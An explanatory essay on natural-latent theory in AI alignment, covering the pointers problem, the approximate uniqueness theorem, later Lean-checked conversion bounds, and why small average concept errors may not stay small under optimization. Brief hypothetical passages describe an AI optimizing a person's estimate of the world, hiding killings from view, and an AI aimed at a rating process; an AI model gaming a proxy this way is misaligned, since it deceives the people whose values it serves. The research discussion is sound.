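# Whether small errors in a recovered human concept stay small under strong optimization

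## Natural latents and the recovery of human concepts

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. This is difficult partly because what people want depends on their concepts, which an AI system may not share. Someone who wants a forest to survive has a concept of a tree, but an AI system assigned to protect that forest has learned its own model of the world, which may or may not contain a matching concept. Since 2023, the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell have worked on a mathematical theory of when a match must exist. Its central object is the *natural latent*, a variable that captures everything two parts of the world have in common and nothing else.

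The theory's cleanest results hold exactly only in idealized cases. In other cases they hold approximately, with an error averaged over the situations that are likely under the models. An AI that acts on a nearly correct version of a human concept may steer the world into situations that were unlikely under both models, so an initially small error may grow.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values are functions of latent variables. A latent variable, or latent, is a variable in an agent's model that the agent infers rather than observes directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all latents. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out that even a ball in plain view is a latent, because the mind receives visual and tactile data and infers the ball from them.

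Wentworth starts from two intuitions that are hard to reconcile. People care about how things actually are, including things they will never check, such as whether a stranger on another continent is happy. But they don't care about the world at the level of physics, and they valued trees long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. So the input to a human value is a high-level variable inside the person's model, rather than the person's own estimate of the world or the world's complete physical state. That variable may not correspond to anything outside the model, since someone could value the happiness of ghosts.

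In his main example, an AI that misses this shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds with visible mass graves very low but doesn't notice killings that the pictures don't show. The AI concludes that the person wants mass killings to stay out of the news. It has learned to optimize the person's estimate of how good the world is, but the person cares about the killings themselves. Asking people to rank the AI's actions directly doesn't help much, because people can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions aren't in their model of the world at all. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering for a premodern thinker.

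An AI that uses the human's model of the world inherits the human's mistakes, but if it uses its own, better model, the variable that the person cares about may not exist there. The pointers problem is to say which variable in another model, or in the world, corresponds to a given latent, and what "corresponds" means. From here on, the *human latent* is the variable in a person's model that a value refers to, and the *recovered latent* is the variable in the AI's model that someone takes to stand for it. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* adds that an AI must do more than keep track of what humans mean by "tree", because its own goals have to be defined in terms of that same variable.

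### Entropy and KL divergence

The theory measures mismatch in bits. The entropy of a variable, H(Y), is the average number of bits one learns from finding out its value. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, but a flip of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. For example, if a friend reports the result of a fair coin flip but gets it wrong one time in ten, the report leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the result. It would leave 0 bits if the friend were always right.

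KL divergence, D(P‖Q), is the average number of extra bits needed to predict outcomes using the probability distribution Q when they in fact follow P. Somebody who believes the nine-in-ten coin is fair needs 0.53 extra bits per toss. All three quantities are averages that weight each outcome by its probability, so a very rare outcome normally adds very little to them.

### Two agents with the same predictions

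Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Alice can stand for a human and Bob for an AI. Both models cover two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and each also contains latents of its own, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. The first assumption is that the agents agree on the observables:

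P[X₁, X₂ | Alice's model] = P[X₁, X₂ | Bob's model].

This shared distribution is the *base distribution*, and all the errors below are averages under it. The two models can have entirely different internal structures and still produce it. Alice might model a long list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob models the same numbers with a large neural network. The agents may also disagree about the rest of the world, as long as they divide this part of it into the same X₁ and X₂.

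The assumption of agreement may not hold between humans and present-day AI. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* notes that language models learned mostly from human-written text, which is a rather different environment from the one people live in. Strong optimization may weaken the agreement further.

Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses. With that guarantee, anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could in principle compute the value of hers.

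### Mediation and redundancy

Two conditions decide whether she can have it. A latent satisfies *mediation* if X₁ and X₂ are independent once one knows the latent:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ].

A latent Λ satisfies *redundancy* if each part alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. In the approximate versions, the mediation error is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and the factored one, and the redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂). The symbol ε (epsilon) is the number of bits to within which a condition holds.

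The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. X₁ and X₂ are the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two well-separated chunks of the gas. Measuring either chunk gives the temperature of both, which is redundancy. Once the temperature is known, the state of one chunk gives no further information about the state of the other, which is mediation.

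Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) explains why this should hold for any observer. Each collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about their velocities, so after a short time the only part of an observer's earlier knowledge that is still useful is the quantities the gas conserves: its total energy (or equivalently its temperature), the number of particles and the volume. A superintelligence with slightly imperfect measurements would end up with the same short list as a human physicist. This is the best case for the theory, because the result depends on the physics of the gas and hardly at all on the architecture of the mind.

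Which latent is natural depends on which parts one picks. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* considers a gas in a piston that exchanges heat and molecules with its surroundings. Separated chunks of this gas share the same temperature, pressure and density. The ideal gas law determines any one of these from the other two, so any pair carries the same information as all three and counts as the same latent. If two such pistons push against each other, their gases must have the same pressure near equilibrium, but their temperatures and densities can differ.

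Some systems have no natural latent. Three flips of a coin with an unknown bias are independent given the bias, but a single flip gives too little information to determine it, and no other candidate does better. With a thousand flips split into two batches of five hundred, either batch gives a decent estimate of the bias, so the bias is an approximate natural latent.

### What the theorem guarantees

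The central theorem is that if one latent, Λ, mediates between the parts and another, Λ′, is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′.

Variations on the gas example make this plausible. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post by the same researchers, observes that a mediator with useless information added is still a mediator. For example, the two chunks are still independent given the temperature, the pressure and the result of an unrelated die roll. One can also remove information from a redundant latent. Whether the gas is hotter than 50°C is a single bit, and it can be determined from either chunk. A mediator therefore contains at least all the information that the parts share, and a redundant latent contains at most that.

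The proof is short when there are two parts and no error. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given any fixed value of Λ, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), since each depends on only one part. By redundancy, both equal Λ′. Λ′ is therefore independent of itself given that value of Λ, so the probability p that it takes any particular value must satisfy p = p², which makes p either 0 or 1. Λ′ then has exactly one possible value for each value of Λ, which means it is a function of Λ.

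Translation between the agents follows directly. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent determines it if his mediates. Bob's latent doesn't have to be natural too, and can include a lot of detail that Alice never thinks about. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in labelling, as the temperature of an ideal gas in kelvin differs from the average kinetic energy of its molecules.

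Wentworth and Lorell also show that Alice cannot get the guarantee under weaker conditions. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. He could also use X₂. If Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each part alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition. So among latents that mediate, only the natural ones are guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latent, whichever mediating latent he chooses.

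The result shows only that there is a function of Bob's latent that equals Alice's. As the authors acknowledge, the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents over which parts of the world. The result is still a big step for the pointers problem because it gives "corresponds" a definite meaning and a condition under which the correspondence is unique.

### Why exact natural latents are rare

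Redundancy without error requires a strict deterministic constraint between the two parts of the world: f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1. Mediation then requires that X₁ and X₂ be independent given this shared value. Wentworth and Lorell show that exact natural latents exist if and only if both conditions hold.

A toy example shows this fragility. Let X₁ and X₂ each take a value from 1 to 4. Half the time both are low (1 or 2) and half the time both are high (3 or 4), and within those ranges they are uniform and independent. The label "low or high" is then an exact natural latent worth 1 bit, and 8 of the 16 combinations have probability zero. Now suppose those 8 combinations are equally likely and together occur 1% of the time. Every value of X₁ can now occur with every value of X₂, so two functions f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) that always agree must both be constant. The label is no longer an exact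 latent. Only the trivial latent remains, which carries no information and mediates only between parts that were already independent.

Information theorists have long known about this discontinuity. In 1973, Gács and Körner proposed measuring what two variables have in common by the entropy of the highest-entropy variable that can be computed from either one alone. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) sets out this definition, which amounts to maximal exact redundancy. In the toy example, this quantity drops from 1 bit to zero as soon as the forbidden combinations become possible. The mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other, falls only from 1 bit to about 0.92.

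The label is also still nearly natural. Its value as read from X₁ conflicts with X₂ in 1% of cases, which gives a redundancy error of 0.08 bits. Mediation still holds exactly.

Real systems are like the second version of the example. Two chunks of a gas give very slightly different estimates of the temperature, and given that temperature they are very nearly, but not exactly, independent. *Natural Latents: The Math* calls zero probabilities "extremely load-bearing" in the exact case and gives near-zero probabilities the same role in the approximate case. Wentworth and Lorell built the theory to tolerate error because they accept that the interesting cases are usually approximate.

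Everyday concepts are further from the ideal than gases are. A single dog may have three legs, so no one dog determines the general properties of dogs, and *Natural Latents: The Concepts* has to use large random sets of dogs as its parts. The same post argues that ordinary words refer to something close to natural latents. There are astronomically many possible rules for sorting one-megabyte images into "dog" and "not dog", yet people usually learn the word from one to five examples, even though no two people have seen the same dogs. They must already have had a short list of candidate concepts, and they must share that list despite having seen different samples of the world. This is decent evidence about humans but weaker evidence about an AI, because humans have similar brains and surroundings. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, from June 2026, objects that work on the theory keeps returning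 to gases, dogs and biased coins and very rarely covers friendship, loyalty or goodness, which are closer to what people would want an AI to get right.

Recovery will be approximate, perhaps very good for temperature and much worse for loyalty. In the approximate theory, "determines" means only that a conditional entropy is close to zero. A footnote to *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether this implies that some function gives the right value with high probability.

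In the toy example, a person might care about the label as given by X₁ while an AI reads it from X₂. When states occur at their usual frequencies, the two labels disagree 1% of the time. But an optimizing AI chooses which states to bring about, and if some of the states in that 1% look especially good by its own reading, it may seek them out.

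## How error passes through the uniqueness theorem

In the toy example, Bob's label leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Anyone who can inspect both labels can calculate that figure. The approximate form of the central theorem covers the harder case, where we know only that Bob's latent nearly mediates between the two parts of the world.

### The approximate theorem

Suppose that Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ with an error of at most ε_med bits. Suppose also that Λ′ is redundant with an error of at most ε_red bits, so that neither H(Λ′ | X₁) nor H(Λ′ | X₂) exceeds ε_red. Wentworth and Lorell prove that

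H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

When Alice wants to translate her concept, Λ is Bob's latent and Λ′ is hers, so the errors on the right belong to different agents. ε_red depends on how well each part of the world determines Alice's latent. ε_med depends on how much dependence between X₁ and X₂ Bob's latent leaves unexplained. People could estimate ε_red by studying their own concept, but they would have to measure ε_med in the AI's model or have some reason to expect it to be low in a good predictor.

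The bound is informative only if it is smaller than H(Λ′), the uncertainty about Alice's latent before anyone looks at Bob's. A yes-or-no concept has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so a bound of 1 bit or more rules nothing out for such a concept.

### Where the proof adds error

The proof uses Bayes nets, which are diagrams whose arrows show what each variable directly depends on. The mediation condition is the diagram X₁ ← Λ → X₂, in which each part of the world depends only on the latent. A diagram's error is the KL divergence between the true probability distribution and one rebuilt using only the dependencies that the arrows allow.

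The claim that Λ determines Λ′ can also be written as a diagram, Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, with the same variable at both ends. The distribution rebuilt from this diagram draws the two copies of Λ′ independently given Λ, so if Λ leaves any uncertainty about Λ′, the copies sometimes differ, whereas in the original distribution they are always equal. The error of this diagram is exactly the conditional entropy H(Λ′ | Λ).

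Wentworth and Lorell prove several rules for changing diagrams while keeping track of the error. Under the bookkeeping rule, weakening a claim does not increase the error. If every distribution that fits one diagram exactly also fits another, then the second diagram's error is no larger than the first's.

The Frankenstein rule combines several diagrams of the same variables, provided that all their arrows are compatible with a single ordering of those variables. The new diagram takes each variable's incoming arrows from any one of the originals, and its error is at most the sum of their errors. This bound holds because a diagram's error is a sum of non-negative terms, one per variable, and the new diagram uses only some of the originals' terms. The proof for two parts doesn't need this rule, but longer arguments in the theory do.

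The proof relies mainly on the "dangly bit" lemma. If X determines Y to within ε bits, then attaching an extra copy of Y to X in any diagram that contains X increases the error by at most ε bits. The added error comes from ignoring what the other variables reveal about Y beyond what X reveals, and this cannot exceed the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known.

The proof in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* then takes four steps:

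1. Start from X₁ ← Λ → X₂. By assumption, its error is at most ε_med.
2. Attach a copy of Λ′ to X₁. This adds at most H(Λ′ | X₁).
3. Attach another copy of Λ′ to X₂, which adds at most H(Λ′ | X₂). The diagram is now Λ′ ← X₁ ← Λ → X₂ → Λ′.
4. Drop X₁ and X₂, which leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′. KL divergence cannot increase when one ignores some of the variables, so this adds nothing.

The error of the last diagram is H(Λ′ | Λ), and the first three steps contribute at most ε_med + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂). The last two terms are each at most ε_red, so H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red, which is the theorem.

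Errors add up in this proof, but they never multiply. It is also hard to see how a better proof could help much. In the toy example, Bob's label mediates exactly, X₁ determines Alice's label exactly, and X₂ determines it to within 0.08 bits. The sum is 0.08 bits, which is the actual uncertainty. (The published form doubles the larger redundancy error, so it gives 0.16.)

The factor of 2 is sometimes necessary. Suppose two machines each break down, independently, on one day in a million, and let Λ′ be whether both are working. Checking one machine leaves about 21 millionths of a bit of uncertainty about Λ′. Because the machines are independent, a latent that carries no information mediates between them. Given that latent, the uncertainty about Λ′ is 41 millionths of a bit, close to the bound of 43. A tighter guarantee therefore requires latents with smaller errors.

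### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median of the results, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. X₁ and X₂ are the first and second batches of flips, Λ is the coin's bias, and Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

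The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch usually has the same median, but may not if the coin is close to fair. Summing over all 1,001² combinations of the number of heads in each batch gives an error of 0.058 bits.

As a rough check, they note that a thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the median is in real doubt only for biases that close to one half. Those biases make up 6% of the possibilities, and each leaves around 1 bit of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

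With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines Carol's median to within about 0.12 bits. An exercise in the paper is to tighten this bound to 0.058 bits by counting the two redundancy errors separately, since one of them is zero. The actual uncertainty about the median, given the bias, is a little lower still, at about 0.041 bits if the number of heads is treated as normally distributed. The published bound is therefore nearly three times the actual uncertainty, which is quite good for a result that uses so few facts about the coin.

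Under the same approximation, 0.058 bits corresponds to the two batches having different medians about 1.8% of the time. This happens almost only when the coin is nearly fair. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the chance that a batch of 1,000 has more tails than heads is below one in a billion.

### Why fewer, larger parts work better

The theorem also covers more than two parts, but Wentworth and Lorell warn that the error bound they can prove grows with the number of parts. If each of 1,000 rolls of a biased die counts as a separate part, for example, one can require at most that any 999 of them determine the bias, and the resulting bound is poor. They recommend splitting the rolls into two batches of 500 instead.

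For a given latent, merging parts into groups can lower the mediation error or the redundancy error but can never raise either. The mediation error is the total dependence between parts that the latent doesn't explain, and dependence between two rolls in the same group no longer counts toward that total. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after looking at one part, and a group contains at least as much information as any of its members.

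More flips can greatly reduce uncertainty about which side Carol's coin favours. A single flip leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so it is hardly better than a guess. A hundred flips leave about 0.13 bits, and ten thousand leave about 0.013. Past the first few flips, a hundred times as much data cuts the uncertainty by a factor of ten.

Grouping must leave at least two parts, because the proof attaches one copy of Λ′ to each of two branches. Grouping also changes what we learn. Two large sets of dogs may each determine what dogs are generally like, but that doesn't guarantee anything about a concept someone has to apply to a single dog, and for many human values the individual case is the important one.

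### Latents that keep some randomness

The natural latents described so far are *deterministic*, because each part of the world nearly fixes their value. A *stochastic* natural latent must still mediate, but it only has to satisfy a weaker form of redundancy. Once one part is known, the other must add almost no information about the latent. This means that I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) are both small, where I(A; B | C) is the average amount of information B adds about A once C is known.

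A discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives an example in which the temperature of a room affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether someone gets goose pimples. Suppose that the mirror gives no information about the skin once the temperature is known, and that either the mirror or the skin alone gives almost as much information about the temperature as both together. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one, because a person who sees both the mirror and the skin still doesn't know the exact temperature.

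Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, but some stochastic natural latents are not deterministic. For example, a deterministic latent with an unrelated random number appended still satisfies the stochastic conditions, even though no observation of the world could reveal that number. Bob's model therefore can't be expected to determine a stochastic latent of Alice's, because that latent may contain randomness that exists only in her model.

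This would matter little if every stochastic natural latent came with a deterministic one of similar quality. The mirror example has such a deterministic latent, which is roughly whether the room is cold enough for the mirror to fog, provided that fog and goose pimples set in at about the same temperature. Researchers also have a practical reason to want to convert stochastic latents into deterministic ones, because stochastic latents are relatively easy to find in data by searching for three variables each of which mediates between the other two.

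### The constant between the two kinds of error

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof that the conversion always works. On 22 August, they announced their own proof, claiming that a stochastic natural latent with error ε over two parts implies a deterministic one with error of at most 9ε.

The authors first resampled the latent, replacing its value with a fresh one drawn from its distribution given X₂ alone. The new latent depends on X₁ only through X₂, so one of the redundancy conditions holds exactly. They believed they had shown that the other errors stay small. They then looked for a latent for which no error could be reduced without increasing another, and merged any of its values that gave the same predictions.

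The resampling step was wrong. Lorell (2025) reported at the end of October that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had shown this about two weeks earlier. In refined versions of their counterexample, resampling could multiply the KL error by an arbitrarily large factor. One version used outcomes with probabilities of around 10⁻⁹⁰, far too rare to affect most averages. Lorell then proved that resampling does preserve the conditions when error is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their midpoint and never exceeds 1 bit. The conversion claim did not use this measure.

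The flaw didn't affect the ε_med + 2ε_red theorem, which assumes deterministic redundancy from the start, but it weakened the case for that assumption. Wentworth and Lorell had kept stochastic latents in their paper because they worried that deterministic ones would lose generality. The flawed proof seemed to remove that worry, and they switched to deterministic latents for the cleaner guarantees.

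A new proof followed on 11 August 2026. Lorell had spent about a month using large language models to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. The result concerns the sum of the errors. Let V be any latent over two finite observables X₁ and X₂. Then some deterministic function Γ of the observables satisfies

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁; X₂ | V) + I(V; X₁ | X₂) + I(V; X₂ | X₁)],

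where C is the same for every distribution, however many values the observables can take. The proof gives C = 1,771. Others then worked on the constant from both sides:

| Value of C | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | upper bound claimed in August 2025 | proof invalid |
| 1,771 | upper bound from August 2026 | proved in Lean |
| 698 | improved upper bound | proved in Lean and successfully rebuilt from a clean copy |
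| 96 | further improved upper bound | submitted to the same Lean project |
| 1.948 | lower bound | reported, with code |

A Lean proof can establish the wrong result if the formal statement differs from the one its author had in mind, and this is a real risk when an AI system writes it. There is good evidence that this did not happen here. Another researcher had independently formalized the conjecture without AI help, and the new proof, with a little connecting code, proved that version too.

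The 9 is not directly comparable with the later figures because it multiplied the largest single error. If each of the three stochastic errors is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so C = 96 limits the deterministic total to 288ε. The true constant is probably much smaller. In numerical searches by Gillen and Harwood, the best deterministic latent never had more than about twice the error of the best stochastic one, and Lorell's experiments also suggested a value near 2. But a guarantee needs a proved constant, and with C = 96, a total stochastic error of 0.001 bits guarantees only that the deterministic total is at most 0.096 bits.

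The result also doesn't guarantee that the latent is useful. Someone who cares about the exact temperature of a room gains little from learning that an AI must have a variable for whether mirrors fog up. Even a constant, which carries no information, has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the mutual information between the parts, which is tiny if they are nearly independent. If the parts nearly determine each other, a copy of X₁ can serve as the latent. In one family of distributions that Gillen and Harwood tested, the best deterministic latent was always a copy when the parts were strongly correlated and a constant otherwise.

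### Why the errors have to be summed

A stronger result that lets Γ have no more mediation error than V and limits only the redundancy errors is false. A reader commenting on the new proof posted a counterexample from the language model Claude Opus 5 that is simple enough to check by hand.

Let X₁ be a fair coin flip and let X₂ be a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Their mutual information is 0.531 bits, and X₂ leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X₁. Let V be a variable that equals X₁ with probability 1%, decided by a separate random draw, and is otherwise blank, so that V is almost constant. Its mediation error is 99% of 0.531 bits, or 0.526, and its redundancy errors total only 0.005 bits.

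A deterministic latent can't reveal X₁ just one time in a hundred, as V does. The stronger version rules out a constant, because its mediation error is 0.531 bits, slightly more than V's 0.526. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times as much as V. This ratio grows without limit as V reveals X₁ less often.

The problem disappears when the errors are summed, since the constant totals 0.531 bits and V about 0.530. Allowing a small fixed amount of extra mediation error would also fix the comparison in this example. But using the sum gives up control over how the error is divided, so a stochastic latent with excellent mediation could have a deterministic counterpart whose mediation is noticeably worse, as long as the total stays within the limit.

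There are also Lean proofs of similar bounds for more than two observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are.

### Several concepts at once

Natural latents describe one shared variable at a time, but human concepts come in families. The idea of a tree, for example, overlaps with the ideas of a branch and a forest. *Condensation* introduces Sam Eisenstat's theory, which has similar aims but deals with a whole collection of latents, each attached to the set of observables it helps to explain. The theory favours collections in which the latents relevant to any group of observables take few more bits to describe than the observables themselves.

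In the ideal case, any single observable that a latent helps to explain determines that latent. If two agents both have ideal collections of latents, their concepts match exactly, provided that a "concept" means a latent together with all the broader latents above it. The exact agreement result for natural latents is a special case. In the approximate case, a natural latent with errors of at most ε also gives a simple condensation with an error of at most 2ε, because the mediation and redundancy errors both contribute.

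With several latents, error can also arise because Alice and Bob divide information differently among their concepts, which can't happen with only one. Information that Alice stores in her concept of a tree may be partly in Bob's concept of a branch. Eisenstat's approximate theorem therefore bounds the uncertainty about one of Alice's concepts given a chosen set of Bob's latents, and that set often has to include somewhat more than the obvious counterpart. A larger set captures more of the information in Alice's concept but makes the translation less specific. The bound also includes terms for any dependence between latents that the ideal structure would forbid.

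Whether concepts still match one to one depends on how well separated they are. Suppose two people summarize a long random walk by recording its position at a few moments, but choose different moments. No entry in one record corresponds to a single entry in the other, but a few entries in one can often predict an entry in the other fairly well. An AI's version of a human concept could be spread over several of its variables in the same way, so someone who picked the single closest variable would have a larger error than the theorem's bound for the whole set. The bounds are also conditional entropies, so they limit the average uncertainty but not how it is distributed across situations.

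## What a small average error leaves open

The approximate theorem limits H(Λ′ | Λ), the uncertainty about the human latent that remains after the recovered one is known. A person who relies on the translation would probably rather know how often it is wrong and how serious its errors are. They can infer a fair amount about the frequency of errors from a limit on entropy, but almost nothing about their seriousness.

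### From bits to wrong answers

The best translation maps each value of the recovered latent to the most probable value of the human latent given it. The footnote in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* left open whether a low conditional entropy makes any such function right with high probability. It does. Hellman and Raviv (1970) show in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* that the best guess is wrong with a probability of at most half the conditional entropy in bits. Zhao, Edakunni and colleagues (2013) trace the inequality to a 1968 paper by Tebbe and Dwyer.

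For a yes-or-no latent, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose that, given some value of the recovered latent, the less likely answer has probability p, so the best guess is wrong with probability p. The remaining entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = ½. Between those two points it arches above the straight line 2p, so p ≤ h(p)/2. Averaging both sides over all values of the recovered latent gives the result. For a latent with more possible values, Hellman and Raviv merge the most likely value with one of the others, apply the bound for one value fewer, and then use the yes-or-no case to split the merged pair again.

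With the 0.12 bits that the theorem allows for Carol's coin, a guess about her median could therefore be wrong 6% of the time. Under the same normal approximation as before, it is actually wrong about 1.3% of the time.

How close the error rate comes to ε/2 depends on how the uncertainty is distributed. If the recovered latent settles a yes-or-no question in 88% of cases and leaves both answers equally likely in the other 12%, the entropy is 0.12 bits and the best guess is wrong 6% of the time, the maximum the bound allows. If the same 0.12 bits is instead spread evenly across all values of the recovered latent, the error rate is only 1.6%. However, knowing the recovered latent reveals which cases are doubtful only in the first example, so the errors in the second can't be anticipated.

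The *disagreement set* is the set of states in which the best translation gives the wrong value of the human latent. (If the observables don't fix a latent, as with the coin's bias, the state must also include the latent's value.) Hellman and Raviv's bound limits this set's probability to ε/2 under the base distribution. The bound applies to the best translation, and finding that translation requires knowing how the two latents vary together. Someone who matches human words to an AI's variables by trial and error may get a worse translation, which would be wrong in more states.

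A set with a low probability can still contain many states. In the toy example from the start, the two labels conflict only 1% of the time, but they conflict in 8 of the 16 possible states, those where one value is low and the other is high.

### Total disagreement in rare states

An average error can be small because the error is small everywhere, or because large errors are rare. The entropy bound doesn't distinguish between these, but it does limit how often large errors occur. The probability that the recovered latent leaves at least t bits of uncertainty about the human latent is at most ε/t. With ε = 0.001, the recovered latent could give no information about a yes-or-no human latent in one case out of a thousand and still meet the bound. If a set of states is much rarer than that, the translation could be wrong in all of them without violating the bound.

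Carol's coin has this kind of error, since nearly all the doubt about her median comes from coins that are close to fair.

Even temperature has rare exceptions. In principle, the left half of a closed container of gas could become hot while the right half becomes cold. At equilibrium this is so improbable that it adds nothing noticeable to the average error. But anyone with a heat pump can produce this state on purpose, and then the chunks give very different temperatures.

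Whether rare failures matter depends on what the AI is doing. *Low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. For an AI that recommends films, a bound on average error is about the right kind of guarantee. If its concept of a good film fails in 1% of cases, people watch some bad films, and if the failure rate starts to rise, the developers can retrain the AI before much harm is done.

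A small average error is less reassuring if one failure is enough to do lasting damage. The Alignment Research Center raises this problem for ordinary machine learning in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. Developers typically train for good average performance, which can fail to control the probability of rare harmful events. An assistant might be safe nearly all the time, but a single suggestion that led to unnecessary large-scale harm would be catastrophic. Existing methods for estimating this risk look for inputs that cause such behaviour, but there may be far too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

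In the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a participant argues that nobody can say in advance which situations will remain unlikely, because a powerful AI would create options that nobody had before or had even thought of. The participant therefore mostly retracts an earlier suggestion that some states are too unlikely to worry about. The argument seems right to me for the base distribution, which describes what the agents expect to observe, because an AI's later actions can change what there is to observe.

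### Distinctions that carry almost no information

Entropy depends only on probabilities, not on what the answers mean. If the true temperature is 20°C, a translation error that gives 21°C counts as much as an equally probable one that gives 500°C. A distinction that rarely comes up adds very little to the entropy, however much depends on it.

Suppose that a dam is expected to break once in 34 years, which is about 2³⁰ seconds. Whether it breaks in any given second carries only h(2⁻³⁰) bits, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, because the roughly 31 bits needed to record when the break happens are spread over 2³⁰ seconds. A recovered latent that tracks everything about the dam except whether it breaks would look almost perfect. The 0.12 bits allowed for Carol's coin would leave room for about four million independent omissions of this size. Yet if a break costs more than 34 years of electricity is worth,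 whether the dam breaks is the most important fact about it. This problem doesn't depend on an optimizer, because the loss is large even when breaks happen at their usual rate.

Even a huge number of examples might not pin down every feature that matters. In the same dialogue, the participant who worries about unlikely situations imagines giving an AI a trillion examples of happiness, such as picnics, camping trips and films with friends. The participant wouldn't mind if the AI also counted emulated people, whose minds run on computers, as happy, but would be horrified if it counted beings that go through the motions of having fun without experiencing anything.

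Everyone having fun in the examples is presumably conscious, so the distinction between conscious and unconscious fun carries zero bits in that data, however many examples of the same kind are added. If the distinction instead came up once in 2³⁰ examples, a trillion examples would include about 930 relevant cases. A learner could notice them, but getting them right would improve its average prediction by at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ bits per example.

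The other participant is more optimistic about the concept itself. They expect an AI to form a roughly human-like concept of happiness even without labelled examples, and think things might turn out all right if developers could aim the AI at that concept. They think the harder problem is that training on human ratings would probably aim the AI at the rating process instead. They may be right that the concept would carry over to strange cases, but a low ε is little evidence of this because strange cases barely affect ε.

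An AI could also decline to act when it is unsure, an option that Hellman and Raviv analyse. With 0.12 bits of uncertainty about a yes-or-no latent, an AI that answers only when it is at least 90% sure gives a wrong answer in at most 2.6% of cases, rather than 6%, and declines in at most about a quarter of cases. This works well for Carol's coin, because the AI can tell that the bias is close to one half. It doesn't help with the dam, because an AI whose latent leaves out the break is always almost certain that the dam will hold, so it never declines.

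### Error that is small everywhere

Now suppose that the error has a limit in every state. Let u(s) be the true value of a state s, and let û(s) be the proxy, which is the value computed from the recovered latent. Suppose that the two differ by at most η in every state the optimizer can reach. Let s* be the reachable state with the highest true value and ŝ the one with the highest proxy value. Then:

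1. u(ŝ) ≥ û(ŝ) − η, because the proxy overstates ŝ by at most η.
2. û(ŝ) ≥ û(s*), because no reachable state has a higher proxy value than ŝ.
3. û(s*) ≥ u(s*) − η, because the proxy understates s* by at most η.

Together these give u(ŝ) ≥ u(s*) − 2η, so an optimizer that picks the state the proxy rates highest loses at most 2η. The loss can be that large. If two states are truly worth 10 and 8 and the proxy rates both 9, then η is 1 and the optimizer may choose the worse state and lose 2.

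The proof doesn't depend on how many states the optimizer searched or how improbable ŝ was. A weaker optimizer that finds a state whose proxy value is within δ of the highest loses at most 2η + δ, so the guarantee improves as the search gets better. Greater power still matters because an AI with more options can reach more states, and η has to bound the error at all of them.

This is the reasoning behind Wentworth's slogan that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people target it. According to the dialogue, an approximation can be "a little off", but it has to be approximately correct everywhere.

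The participant with the trillion examples wasn't convinced at first. At 20, they had tried to maximize the number of pages they read per day, and had predictably moved to lighter, faster books. The 2η bound doesn't require the bad states to be strange, so it applies here even though light books are hardly an edge case and this looks more like a poor approximation than a failure to generalize. For light books, pages per day was a poor measure of what this reader wanted, and those books were available from the start. η was therefore large, even if the measure worked reasonably well for the books they had been choosing before.

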